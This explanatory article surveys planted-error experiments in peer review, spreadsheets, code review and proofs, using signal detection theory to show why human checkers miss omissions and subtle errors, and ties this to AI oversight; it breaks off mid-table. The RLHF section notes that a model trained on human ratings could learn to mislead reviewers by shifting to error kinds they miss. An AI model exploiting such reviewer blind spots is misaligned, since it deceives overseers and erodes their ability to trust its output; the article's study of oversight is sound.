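# Why human reviewers miss planted errors and what that means for AI oversight

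## What does a planted-error experiment measure?

A planted-error experiment tests how well someone checks a piece of work. The experimenter inserts mistakes at known places in a sound or nearly sound document, gives it to checkers and counts how many of the mistakes they report. Medical journals were testing their own reviewers this way by the late 1990s. Researchers have since planted errors in questions, computer code and the output of AI systems, and recently the checkers have often been AI systems.

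The results matter for AI because people supervise AI systems largely by reading their output. Laws and ethical guidelines around the world call for human oversight of AI in high-risk uses, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that such oversight depends on people detecting errors reliably. Developers also rely on human judgement during development, when they train models to give answers that people rate highly. An error that readers tend to overlook can go undetected at both stages.

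### Setting up the test

Most experimenters start from real documents. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) tested reviewer training at the BMJ, a medical journal, in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*. They took three published papers, removed the authors' names, changed the titles and any mention of where the research took place, and inserted both major and minor errors.

A planted error can be a false statement or an omission, where information the reader needs is missing. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, working from a list of 62 types, and found the first batch far too easy for the AI reviewers being tested. Litvak made harder errors by deleting information. One deletion removed the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure, which introduced no false statement but left readers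 unable to judge the result.

Litvak's false start also shows that the experimenter decides how hard the test is. A detection rate of 70% therefore depends on the errors planted as well as the checker, so comparing rates across studies is risky. One remedy is to grade the errors by how obvious they are. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted subtle, clear and blatant versions of each type of error in astrophysics and machine-learning papers. Their numerical errors range from a figure that differs in the second decimal between the abstract and the body to a set of percentages that add up to more than 100. They also spread twelve errors over three copies of each paper, with at most four in any copy, to keep the density of errors closer to that of an ordinary manuscript.

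Reviewers may behave differently when they know they are being tested. Schroter and colleagues told theirs, and conceded that people might make less effort because the task was artificial, or more because someone was watching. Some of their reviewers traced the test papers to the published originals, which might have led them to assume that the paper was good, or to realise that someone had tampered with it and look harder. Godlee and colleagues tested the effect of knowing directly in a 1998 trial at a general medical journal. They sent a paper with eight planted weaknesses to five groups of reviewers, one of which believed it was an ordinary submission, and found no significant difference between the groups in how many weaknesses the reviewers raised. With 221 reports spread over five groups, the trial could easily have missed a small effect, but van Rooyen, Godlee and Evans, in a study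 of review quality, also saw no sign that people behaved differently when they knew of the study. Other investigators have still chosen secrecy. For a trial listed on the registry site MedPath, they fabricated a whole manuscript and recruited reviewers on an opt-out basis, so that nobody would know the paper belonged to a study.

Counting the planted errors that reviewers found takes judgement, because reviewers write free text and someone has to decide whether a remark such as "the outcome measure is unclear" amounts to finding the error. In the study by Schroter and colleagues, two researchers scored the reports without knowing who had written them, and their scores agreed closely (a correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement). Studies of AI reviewers usually use an AI judge, a model that evaluates other models' outputs, to do this matching. Zubeldia and colleagues used three judges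 from different companies and took the majority verdict; all three agreed in 93.5% of cases.

Scorers can count only the errors a checker wrote down, so the number reported is a lower bound on the number noticed. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, described unknowingly reviewing a doctored paper for the BMJ. Greenhalgh told the editors that the paper was beyond repair, listed three fatal flaws, and offered to supply more, but they never asked. Such a reviewer would be scored as having missed most of the errors, though the verdict was right and the reading may have been thorough. Schroter and colleagues acknowledge the same possibility in their trial. The gap between errors noticed and errors reported is probably widest where a checker needs only one good reason to reject. It matters less when the task is to accept or reject a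 single answer.

Published papers contain plenty of natural errors, but nobody knows how many. A reviewer who finds three problems in an ordinary manuscript may have found all of them or a tenth of them. Asking a second reviewer doesn't settle it because, as Litvak points out, human reviews vary too much in quality to serve as the standard. An experimenter who plants errors knows what they are and can count how many a reviewer finds. However, planted errors may not resemble the ones that authors and AI systems make by themselves.

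### What a detection rate leaves out

The detection rate is the share of planted errors that a checker reports. A checker can reach 100% by flagging everything, so interpreting the rate also requires knowing how often the checker flags correct material as wrong. Many studies don't measure these false alarms.

Litvak acknowledges not counting false alarms, which makes the results hard to interpret. The AI reviewer that caught the most planted errors, 71 of the 100, made 512 comments on the ten papers. The one that caught the fewest, 30, made only 125. The higher-scoring system may have understood the papers better, or it may just have commented on more things, since it caught fewer planted errors per comment (14 per 100 comments, against 24 for the low scorer). We can't tell which without knowing how many of the other comments were justified, and the original papers had flaws of their own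 that nobody had catalogued.

Zubeldia and colleagues dealt with this by giving every reviewer a fourth copy of each paper with no planted errors, then judging which complaints about that copy were false alarms. Of the eleven earlier systems and benchmarks they compare with their own, they credit only one with a proper control of this kind. *To Err Is Human* (2025), a study of mistakes in published AI papers, used two separate tests. In one, the researchers planted 90 mistakes in copies of papers and measured what share their AI checker caught. In the other, people judged which of the issues the checker had flagged in 60 published papers were real mistakes.

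The share of flags that are correct is useful to know, but it differs from the false alarm rate because it depends on how common errors are. A checker might flag 69% of wrong statements and 31% of correct ones. In a text where half the statements are wrong, 69% of that checker's flags will be correct. The share falls to about 2% for the same checker if only one statement in a hundred is wrong.

A detection rate can be badly misleading on its own because it doesn't show how often a reviewer rejects correct work. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five AI models to audit restaurant recommendations, each of which was either correct or broke exactly one of the user's stated requirements. The models could always see the evidence of the breach. Each recommendation came with an account of how carefully an assistant had checked it, and the experiment varied this account.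 Detection never fell below 99% for any model, and nearly all the rejections of wrong recommendations named the requirement that was broken, so the models were not just lucky. But as the account grew more elaborate, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96% of them.

When reviewers must accept or reject each item, results can also be reported as a wrong approval rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers accept as correct. This equals 100% minus the detection rate. The literature uses "false positive rate" for two opposite mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, call the wrong approval rate the "human false positive rate", because their positive verdict is "correct". Zubeldia and colleagues use "false-positive rate" for complaints about sound text.

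### Sensitivity and the response criterion

Signal detection theory describes detections and false alarms in a single model. It assumes that every item looks suspicious to the checker to some degree. Wrong items look more suspicious on average, but some correct items look more suspicious than some wrong ones. The checker objects to any item whose suspiciousness passes a certain threshold.

The results then depend on two separate things, the checker's sensitivity and their response criterion. Sensitivity is how well the checker can tell wrong items from correct ones, regardless of how readily they object. In signal detection theory, it is the distance between the average impressions that wrong and correct items make on the checker. The response criterion is how much evidence the checker needs before calling something an error.

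Suppose that Ana and Ben each check the same 100 wrong statements and 100 correct ones. Ana catches 69 of the errors and raises 31 false alarms. Ben catches 50 and raises 16. On detection rate alone Ana is clearly the better checker. The usual measure of sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", gives another answer:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 69% becomes about 0.5, 31% about −0.5 and 16% about −1. For Ana, d′ is 0.5 − (−0.5), or 1. For Ben it is 0 − (−1), which is also 1. They are equally good at telling wrong from right, but Ben is less ready to object. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) defines c, a measure of the criterion, as the average of the two z values with its sign reversed. Ana's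 c is 0, so she leans neither way. Ben's is 0.5, and a positive value means that a checker is conservative. If Ben relaxed his criterion by half a standard deviation, he would get the same results as Ana, including her false alarms.

| Checker | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Ben | 50% | 16% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Ben, with real improvement | 69% | 16% | 1.5 | 0.25 |

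The last row shows better checking, with more errors caught and no increase in false alarms. Telling Ben to "be more critical" may only move him to Ana's row, and detection rates alone cannot distinguish the two outcomes. Radiology has made practical use of this distinction. Stanislaw and Todorov recall that radiologists in the 1940s were disturbed to find colleagues reading the same X-ray differently. Differing criteria turned out to be partly responsible, and radiologists were then told to go through all images with a low criterion and re-examine the suspicious ones with a high one.

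The measure is independent of the criterion only if the impressions from wrong and from correct items both follow bell curves of the same width, and Stanislaw and Todorov consider the equal widths the more doubtful assumption. It also can't be calculated directly from rates of 0% or 100%, where z is infinite, so researchers first adjust such rates slightly toward 50%. Finally, it requires a count of the correct items that the checker could have flagged. That count is available when the checker accepts or rejects a set of answers, but not when they review a 20-page manuscript, which is one reason studies of manuscript review mostly report detection alone.

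### From peer review to approval training

The oldest of these experiments took place in journal peer review. An author submits a manuscript, and an editor sends it to a few researchers who know the field. They read it, usually unpaid and often anonymously, write a report on its weaknesses, and recommend publication, revision or rejection to the editor, who decides. Reviewers generally work from the authors' text and do not repeat the research. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that reviewers at the BMJ found on average fewer than three of the nine major errors planted in a test paper.

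Approval training uses human judgement for another purpose. Its usual form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Wen and colleagues describe in three steps. Developers first collect people's ratings of a model's outputs. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, since asking a person about every output would cost too much. Finally, they adjust the original model over many rounds so that its outputs score highly with the reward model. The developers want correct answers, but the ratings are opinions from people who often work under time limits, and the reward model only approximates those opinions. Any weakness in the ratings can pass into the reward model.

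A journal reviewer who misses an error may let a flawed paper into print, whereas in approval training a missed error earns the flawed answer a high rating, which helps determine what the model does next. If reviewers miss some kinds of error more often than others, training could teach the model to replace the kinds they usually catch with the kinds they often miss. Switching between kinds would not raise its ratings if reviewers missed all of them equally often.

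## How many planted errors do manuscript reviewers find?

In two trials at the BMJ, reviewers reported between a quarter and a third of the serious errors experimenters had planted. Reviewers at two orthopaedic journals, where the errors were subtler, reported fewer than a fifth. Most of the BMJ's reviewers had years of practice, and training helped them only a little, and the benefit faded. Whether a reviewer liked the paper's result seems to have mattered more.

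### Three trials at medical journals

In their 1998 trial at the BMJ, Godlee and colleagues took a paper that the journal had accepted but not yet printed and worked eight weaknesses into it. Just over half of the 420 reviewers they approached sent back a report, and these reviewers mentioned two of the eight weaknesses on average. Martyn, one of the trial's three authors, retells it in *Peer review* (2011) as an imaginary conversation between a journal editor and Socrates. In this account, a few reviewers commented on four or five of the errors and more of them on one or two, "but quite a lot didn't detect any".

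The trial mainly tested two reforms. Hiding the authors' names was meant to reduce bias, and making reviewers sign their reports was meant to make them more accountable. Neither changed the number of weaknesses reviewers reported, which averaged between 1.7 and 2.1 in every group. But hiding the names may have changed the verdicts. Reviewers who did not know who had written the paper had about half the odds of recommending rejection, although the confidence interval (0.3 to 1.0) reaches 1, which would mean no effect. If the difference is real, knowing the authors made reviewers harsher without making them list more faults.

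In the same year, Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues published *Who reviews the reviewers?*, for which they sent a made-up paper to reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The fake paper described a trial of a migraine treatment and contained 10 major and 13 minor errors. They received 203 reviews. Reviewers who recommended acceptance found 17.3% of the major errors, those who wanted revisions found 29.6%, and those who recommended rejection found 39.1%. Most worryingly, 68% of the reviewers failed to notice that the fake paper's results did not support its conclusions.

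Schroter and colleagues ran the largest of the three trials to test reviewer training. Over the course of the study, they sent 607 BMJ reviewers the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. According to their 2008 analysis, reviewers found on average 2.58 (29%) of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 (30%) in the second and 3.0 (33%) in the third. *Keep calm and carry on*, a 2022 article critical of peer review, reports that between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each paper and that the standard deviation for the first paper was 1.9. A reviewer one standard deviation above the average would therefore have found four or five of the nine major errors, and a reviewer one below it would have found one or none.

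Unfamiliar subject matter is unlikely to explain these numbers. Schroter and colleagues chose trials about medical records and communication because every field of medicine involves both, and they describe the papers as straightforward accounts of randomised trials. The reviewers don't seem to have rushed, either. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a 2016 meta-analysis, reports that trained reviewers spent an average of 117 minutes and untrained reviewers 109.

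The averages may even overstate how many errors the BMJ's reviewers as a whole would find. The researchers assessed 1,256 reviewers for the trial, and 609 volunteered. The weaker volunteers were also more likely to drop out. Reviewers who completed only the first paper found an average of 2.11 major errors in it, compared with 2.67 for those who went on to at least one more. The later averages exclude the dropouts, which could explain part of the apparent rise from one paper to the next.

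Smith (2006), the BMJ's former editor, writes in *Peer review* that nobody in either BMJ trial spotted all the errors, some reviewers spotted none, and most spotted about a quarter. The similar results from different papers are reassuring, but experimenters at one journal may tend to plant errors of similar difficulty. The test papers were also much worse than the ones a BMJ reviewer usually receives, since the journal rejected 60% of submissions without sending them out for review. An ordinary manuscript might contain one or two serious errors, and these trials don't show whether reviewers would find a larger or smaller share of those.

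There is little newer evidence in general. In a survey of randomised experiments in working peer-review systems, revised in January 2026, Boudreau still describes research on what causes reviewers' behaviour as limited.

### Errors that most reviewers caught, and errors they didn't

The BMJ reviewers missed some kinds of error more often than others. In all three papers, they most often reported biased randomisation, where the way researchers assign participants to treatments could make the groups differ from the start. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection mentioned it. By contrast, Schroter and colleagues warn editors not to rely on reviewers to find errors that concern a study's context.

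One plausible reason is that people learning to appraise clinical trials soon learn to check the randomisation, which the methods section describes. Readers have to think of asking for themselves whether a study was worth doing or how it fits with earlier work.

The difference between easy and hard errors matters to an editor, who usually has more than one report. Suppose each reviewer has a 29% chance of reporting any given error. Two reviewers working separately would together report half of the errors (1 − 0.71² = 0.50). If each reviewer instead has a 50% chance with half of the errors and an 8% chance with the other half, the average reviewer still reports 29%, but two together report only 45%, and most of what the second reviewer adds is more easy errors. Even with three reviewers, each hard error has a 78% chance of being missed by all three. These percentages are invented, but the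 same pattern holds for any set of errors that differ in difficulty.

### A day of training

Hardly anyone is trained to review papers, as the editor in Martyn's dialogue admits to Socrates. Schroter and colleagues therefore tried training reviewers. One group attended a full day of face-to-face teaching, and another received a package of exercises to work through alone. Both kinds of training covered what BMJ editors want from a review and how to appraise a randomised trial. A control group received no training.

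All three groups had done about equally well on the first paper, before the training. On the second paper, two to three months after the training, the control group found 2.13 major errors, the face-to-face group 2.96 and the self-taught group 3.14, so training helped reviewers find roughly one more error out of nine. On the third paper, which the researchers describe as a test six months after the training, the control group found 2.71, the face-to-face group 3.18 and the self-taught group 3.37. The gap had narrowed, and it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers had adjusted for the groups' scores on the first paper and for the number of comparisons.

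The trained reviewers' scores rose slightly, so they don't show that the reviewers forgot what they had learned. The control group's scores rose more, possibly because of practice or because the third paper was easier than the second. A Cochrane review of this and other training trials similarly concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

Of the reviewers who attended the workshop and gave an opinion, 81% had expected their reviews to improve, as had 82% of those who used the self-teaching package. But when two editors rated every review on a five-point scale, the self-taught group scored 0.29 points higher than the control group on the second paper, which was less than the 0.4 points the researchers had set before the trial as the smallest difference that would matter to an editor.

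Training had a more durable effect on what reviewers recommended. In the self-taught group, 92% recommended rejecting the second paper and 91% the third, compared with 76% and 74% of the control group. These were better recommendations, since all the papers deserved rejection. But because nobody in the trial reviewed a sound paper, we can't tell whether training made people better at telling flawed papers from sound ones (higher sensitivity, in signal detection terms) or just readier to reject any paper (a lower response criterion).

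### Liking the result

One of the earliest findings in this area came from a typing mistake. In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) tested whether reviewers judge a study by its methods or by its results. The test paper described an invented experiment on whether rewarding children for an activity reduces their interest in it once the rewards stop. Mahoney sent it to 75 people who had reviewed for the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, which championed behaviourist methods such as rewards. They presumably wanted the experiment to show that rewards do no harm.

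All the reviewers received the same introduction and description of the method. One group saw results that supported the behaviourist view. For a second group, Mahoney swapped the labels and data of two curves on the graph so that the results contradicted that view. A third group saw no results. The last two groups saw ambiguous results, which the discussion interpreted as supporting the behaviourist view for one group and contradicting it for the other.

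Mahoney unintentionally left errors in the manuscript. The method section said that the researchers had randomly divided eight children into threes, which is impossible, and the results table listed 12 children. An associate editor of the journal had approved the introduction and method beforehand, apparently without noticing the problem. Mahoney later counted how many of the 67 completed reviews mentioned the contradiction.

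| What the reviewers read | Average rating of the method (0 to 6) | Reviewers who noticed the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Results supporting their presumed view | 4.2 | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| Results contradicting it | 2.4 | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| No results | 3.4 | 5 of 14 (36%) |
| Mixed results, discussion supporting their view | 2.5 | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Mixed results, discussion contradicting it | 2.7 | 4 of 14 (29%) |

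In the first two rows, reviewers who disliked the results were almost three times as likely to notice a mistake that had nothing to do with the results' direction. They also rated the method much lower, although it was the same in both versions. One reviewer of the favourable version called it "a very fine study", while a reviewer of the unfavourable one complained that "there are so many problems with this paper".

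Still, the comparison is weak evidence on its own, because it rests on 26 people and Mahoney thought of making it only after finding the mistake. The two groups with mixed results also don't fit the pattern. Reviewers in those groups noticed the mistake more often when the discussion agreed with them, although with so few people that difference could easily be chance.

Emerson and colleagues later tested the same idea deliberately, with far more reviewers. Their trial, published in 2010, used an invented study of antibiotics in joint replacement and spine surgery. All the patients had supposedly received a dose before the operation, and half continued for another 24 hours. The paper had two versions that differed only in their results. One treatment worked better than the other in the first version, and neither clearly did in the second. Science News' *Journal bias*, a report from the congress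 where the team first presented the work, describes five subtle errors, placed identically in both versions. The reviewers had agreed that they might receive a test paper during the year, but nobody told them when it arrived.

The team received 210 reviews from two orthopaedic journals. Reviewers of the no-difference version found an average of 0.85 of the five errors (17%), and reviewers of the positive version found 0.41 (8%). A summary by EASE, the European Association of Science Editors, lists two further signs of bias. Reviewers gave the positive version a higher score for its methods section (8.24 against 7.53), although that section was identical in both versions, and a larger share recommended it for publication (97.3% against 80.0%).

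Because the team assigned the versions at random, the result must have caused the difference in the number of errors reported, but it is less clear how. Reviewers who like a result may read the methods less closely and miss the errors, or they may notice the errors and decide that they aren't worth mentioning. In both cases, the editor doesn't learn about the errors. The lower methods score suggests that reviewers of the no-difference version were more critical in general, so they may also have made more unjustified complaints. Nobody seems to have counted those, so the doubling could reflect a lower response criterion instead of more careful reading.

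A paper's language, as well as its results, can probably win a reviewer over. At the same congress, Povl Riis, a former editor of the *Danish Medical Journal*, told Science News about an earlier experiment in which Scandinavian reviewers received a paper either in English or in their own language, with the same errors in both. They rated the English version as stronger and missed more of its errors. They may have missed more partly because a text in a foreign language is harder to check, but that wouldn't explain why they thought the paper was better.

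Reviewers have also found fault where earlier reviewers found little. Smith recounts an experiment in which Peters and Ceci took 12 published psychology papers from prestigious institutions, replaced the authors' names and institutions with invented ones, and resubmitted each paper to the journal that had published it. Three journals recognised the paper. Eight of the other nine papers were rejected for poor quality, not for lack of originality. The experiment doesn't cleanly measure false alarms, because a published paper may be bad and nobody resubmitted the same papers under their original names for comparison. But it shows that a list of criticisms may reveal little about a paper when we don't know what the same reviewers would say about a good one.

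### Do reviewers stop at the first fatal flaw?

All of these experiments count the errors that reviewers wrote down. Trisha Greenhalgh, who unknowingly reviewed one of the BMJ's test papers, listed three fatal flaws and stopped, and is "sure many reviewers would have done what I did". A busy reviewer who has found enough to reject a paper has little reason to keep looking, much as people searching an image often stop after finding one target. If most reviewers work this way, the counts measure how many errors it takes to reject a paper and are weak evidence of how many the reviewer could find.

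Reviewers who did not recommend rejection reported fewer errors than those who did, the opposite of what we would expect if reviewers missed errors because they stopped after finding one they considered fatal. In the study by Baxt and colleagues, reviewers who wanted to accept the paper reported less than half as many major errors as those who wanted to reject it. Schroter and colleagues found the same pattern in all three of their test papers. Fewer than 40% of their reviewers who did not recommend rejection had noticed the biased randomisation, which was the easiest error to find.

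Greenhalgh could still be partly right. Someone who notices many errors is more likely to recommend rejection, and the experiments by Emerson and Mahoney suggest that someone who dislikes a paper also reports more of its errors. Both effects would make the rejecters' lists longer even if many of the rejecters stopped early. So the 39% that Baxt's rejecters reported may well underestimate what they could have found. Editors should worry about the reviewers who wanted to accept the paper, and the 17% they reported can't be an underestimate for this reason.

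Stopping early also doesn't explain why, in Martyn's account, many BMJ reviewers found none of the eight weaknesses. A reviewer who stops at a fatal flaw still reports it, and would score zero only if that flaw wasn't one of those planted. Stopping early explains even less in Emerson's trial, where almost everyone who read the positive version recommended publishing it. Hardly anyone can have stopped because they thought the paper unpublishable, yet they reported 8% of the errors. Some may have noticed more but considered them too minor to mention, since these errors were subtle.

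Greenhalgh also complains in the letter, more broadly, that the BMJ's staff treated reviewing as a technical matter of spotting errors when it is really a matter of interpretation and judgement. Many reviewers see their work that way, which suggests scoring them on their verdicts instead. They do better by that measure. On the first BMJ paper, 70% of the reviewers who stayed in the trial recommended rejection, as did 58% of those who later dropped out. Schroter and colleagues considered rejection the most appropriate recommendation for papers this bad. Some of the other reviewers asked for major revisions, but between three and four reviewers in ten did not reject a paper with nine major errors. Judging whether a paper's results support its conclusions also takes interpretation, and two thirds of the reviewers in the migraine study failed at that.

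## Which kinds of error get past human checkers?

The clearest evidence is that human checkers miss omissions and errors that only outside knowledge can reveal. They are much better at catching familiar kinds of mistakes, especially when they are looking for them. Experiments with computer code, spreadsheets and mathematical proofs had similar results to the journal trials, although there is little evidence about some kinds of error.

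Different checkers also tend to miss the same errors. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) asked 60 students to inspect a spreadsheet with eight planted errors, first alone and then in groups of three. Alone, they caught 63% of the errors. If all eight had been equally hard to find, three people pooling their lists would have caught about 95% (1 − 0.37³). The groups caught only 83%, and their discussions never turned up an error that all three members had missed on their own. The shortfall suggests that some errors were much harder to find than others, as in the journal trials. Panko also reports that certain types were especially difficult.

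We can sort errors by what a checker must do to notice them. To find an omission, they must think of something the text doesn't mention. To notice that a claim is slightly wrong, they must compare it precisely with what they know. To spot a contradiction between distant passages, they must remember one while reading the other. To catch an overstated conclusion, they must judge how much the results can support. Only people with knowledge from outside the document can see some errors, and complexity or a show of technical detail can hide others.

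### Omissions

Nothing on the page shows that information is missing, so a reader has to know what should be there. Medical journals have a standard, the CONSORT checklist, for what a report of a randomised trial should contain, so researchers can count omissions in real papers without planting any. In *Impact of peer review on reports of randomised trials*, Hopewell, Collins and colleagues (2014) counted omissions in reports of 93 trials from a group of journals that publish every version of a manuscript along with the reviewers' comments.

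One item on the checklist is allocation concealment, which means that whoever enrols patients can't foresee which treatment the next one will get. Without it, a doctor might steer sicker patients towards one group. Of the 93 reports, 59 did not describe it when submitted. Only nine of those (15%) added a description during review, and the other 50 (54% of all the reports) still did not describe it in the final version. The share of manuscripts that added missing information was 19% for blinding (whether patients and staff knew who was getting which treatment) and 24% for the method of producing the random sequence.

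These figures only approximate detection rates, because authors sometimes ignored a reviewer's request and the journals did not usually publish the editors' comments. But the reviewers' own comments addressed the trial's design, including randomisation and blinding, in only 31% of the manuscripts. The journals endorsed CONSORT, yet reviewers mentioned it for just 20 of the 93 papers. Someone with the CONSORT checklist could find the gaps fairly quickly, since Hopewell and colleagues took only 15 to 20 minutes to check each report.

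Reviewers at the BMJ had similar trouble with descriptions of treatments. In *Do reviewers and editors detect inadequate descriptions of treatments?*, Schroter, Glasziou and Heneghan examined 51 trials that the journal published in 2006. In 57% of them, the description lacked enough detail for anyone else to repeat the treatment. The procedure was unclear in 53% of the papers, while the setting was unclear in only 6%. Reviewers and editors missed most of these problems. The main failure was in noticing them, since authors fixed about two thirds of those that were noticed.

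Experts can overlook a gap even in a short list about their own trade. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed experienced mechanics a diagram of reasons a car might not start. It had seven branches, including the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, and the last was "all other problems". The mechanics imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start and estimated how many failures belonged to each branch. A second group of mechanics saw the diagram with three branches removed. The failures from those branches now belonged under "all other problems", but the second group's estimate for that category exceeded the first group's by only half as much as it should have, and people who weren't mechanics did even worse.

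Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested several explanations and found that the main one was availability, or how easily the missing causes came to mind. The diagram apparently did little to remind people of causes it didn't show. Nobody asked the mechanics to look for missing branches, and they might have done better if someone had.

Computer code can also omit something important, such as a check on what users type in. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review a program for managing employees' vacations. Every participant's copy lacked such a check. In one version, the omission let an attacker type database commands into an input field, a well-known attack called SQL injection. In the other, it let an employee buying extra days off enter a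 negative number and receive money instead of paying.

Of the 80 participants who reviewed the code open to SQL injection, 52 (65%) found the flaw. Of the 66 who reviewed the version with the negative number, only 14 (21%) found it, although both flaws had the same cause and needed the same kind of fix. The SQL injection code contained a clue, a line that pasted the user's input straight into a database query, and textbooks teach developers to distrust such lines. The other version had no equally well-known pattern. People may therefore be fairly good at catching an omission when something in the document reminds them of it.

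The researchers then told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again. Thirteen of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection now found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the negative number did, even though that flaw takes no advanced security knowledge to understand. Some of those who still missed it had noticed a different planted bug and thought it was the vulnerability.

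### Claims close to the truth

Readers are more likely to miss a claim that is nearly right than one that is wildly false, because it conflicts with less of what they know. In the standard laboratory example, people are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, and many answer even though they know it was Noah. In a manuscript, the same kind of error might be a figure that is slightly off.

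There is little direct evidence from outside the laboratory on how much an error's closeness to the truth affects whether people catch it. The nearest equivalent in code is a program that works for almost every input. Besides the missing check, Braz and colleagues planted a bug that affected only an unusual case, and 76 of the 146 participants (52%) found it. The vacation program also worked properly as long as nobody entered a negative number. But we can't tell from either result how many people would have noticed a program that was wrong most of the time, which is the comparison we need.

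Mathematical proofs allow a rougher comparison. Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, tracked the eye movements of 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year mathematics students as they judged six short proofs. The mathematicians reliably rejected the three proofs that contained clear mistakes, but the students did not. Clear mistakes in short proofs are therefore one kind of error that experts catch well. In earlier work by Selden and Selden, eight undergraduates judging four proofs did no better than chance.

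The mathematicians disagreed about whether the other three proofs were valid, splitting six to six on one of them. One mathematician thought that proof was "probably valid" but worried about its unstated assumptions. Weber had earlier found similar disagreement among eight mathematicians who judged the four proofs that Selden and Selden had used. They were unanimous on only two, and one or two people dissented on each of the others.

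Inglis and Alcock offer two explanations for why mathematicians disagreed about whether to accept a proof. Some may have seen problems that others overlooked, or they may have had different standards for how much a proof can leave to the reader. If the standards differ, a mathematician who accepts the proof hasn't missed anything. The closer an error is to being correct, the more likely competent people are to disagree about whether it is an error, which makes detection rates for such errors hard to interpret.

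### Contradictions between distant passages

Two statements can each look reasonable and still contradict each other, as with Mahoney's accidental mistake about the number of children. Across all five versions of the paper, 29 of the 67 reviewers (43%) mentioned it. That figure may overstate how well people compare distant passages, because reviewers could tell something was wrong from the method section alone, which divided eight children into groups of three.

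Eye movements suggest one reason such contradictions might get through. Mathematicians in Weber's study said they first skimmed a proof for the overall picture and then returned to the details, but Inglis and Alcock saw no sign of this. On average, their mathematicians had used half their reading time before they first looked at a proof's last line, and their students had used two thirds. The mathematicians looked back and forth between neighbouring lines more often than the students did. This is a good way to check whether each step follows from the one before, but it wouldn't help much with a number on page 2 that conflicts with a table on page 14.

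But the proofs were only a few lines long, and people may read a long document differently. There is less evidence for this class of error than for most of the others. A useful experiment would be to place the same two contradictory statements at different distances apart in otherwise identical copies of a document.

### Conclusions stronger than the results

A paper may report its results accurately and then claim more than they show, for instance by recommending a treatment that did not clearly help. Reviewers have the relevant information, but they must judge which conclusions it supports. In the fake migraine trial, 68% of the reviewers failed to notice that the results did not support the conclusions.

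Reviewers of real trials seem more alert to overstated conclusions than that figure suggests. Hopewell and colleagues found that reviewers commented on the conclusions in 30 of the 93 manuscripts, and that authors toned them down in 27. Authors added a description of allocation concealment to only nine. A conclusion is short and prominent, and a reviewer who finds it too strong can ask for milder wording without requiring more research.

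However, nobody counted how many of the 93 manuscripts originally overstated their results. The 27 corrections would cover nearly all of those manuscripts if there were 30, but only about a third if there were 80, so the detection rate could be as poor as the one in the migraine study.

Reviewers can also introduce problems of this kind. The changes they requested led authors to inflate the conclusions of three manuscripts. In 15 cases, authors added unplanned analyses that reviewers had asked for, and the final papers did not disclose that they were unplanned. Readers need to know this because someone who tries enough unplanned analyses will probably find an impressive result by chance.

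### Errors that need outside knowledge or context

Sometimes a document gives no sign that anything is wrong. *Less is More* (2022), a later experiment on code review, asked 150 developers to review a program that registered users for a website. The program protected passwords with MD5, an old method of scrambling data that attackers can now defeat. It would run without trouble, and only a reader who knew about MD5's weakness could tell that it was unsafe. The program's second flaw was that it wrote the user's email address and unscrambled password into a log file whenever a certain database error occurred.

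The experimenters gave 33 of the developers no instruction about security. Seven of them (21%) reported the MD5 problem and one (3%) reported the log file. The developer who reported the log file worked for a bank that sent its staff warnings about sensitive information in logs.

Many developers evidently had the knowledge to find the security problems but didn't use it unless someone prompted them. When the experimenters asked the remaining 117 developers to look for security problems, 62% found the MD5 problem and 46% the log file. Uninstructed developers who missed the MD5 problem gave lack of knowledge as the reason most often. One participant in that group had been concentrating on the code's structure and readability, and another assumed that somebody else would assess its security.

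An instruction can't give people knowledge they lack. Over a third of the instructed developers still missed the MD5 problem, and those who had received only the instruction mostly blamed a lack of knowledge or experience. Some of the 117 had also received a checklist whose questions pointed to both flaws, but it made no significant difference. Checklists may therefore not always help as much as one helped the researchers who checked trial reports, whose whole task was to fill it in.

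Reviewers can also miss familiar kinds of error. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues asked developers to find vulnerabilities in a web application, including SQL injection. Braz's team describes the developers' success as relatively low, even though they knew they were reviewing for security. In medicine, BMJ reviewers also did poorly on errors about a study's context.

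### Complexity and technical display

Readers who can't follow a passage can't check it, and some may give its author the benefit of the doubt. *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) tested whether meaningless mathematics makes research look better. Two hundred people with postgraduate degrees each rated the abstracts of two published papers from 0 to 100. One paper was about food sharing among islanders and the other about job seekers with criminal records. For each participant, one abstract ended with an extra sentence that announced a mathematical model and gave an equation. Eriksson had adapted the sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and it made no sense in either abstract.

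| Field of the rater's degree | Raters | Average effect of the equation on the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
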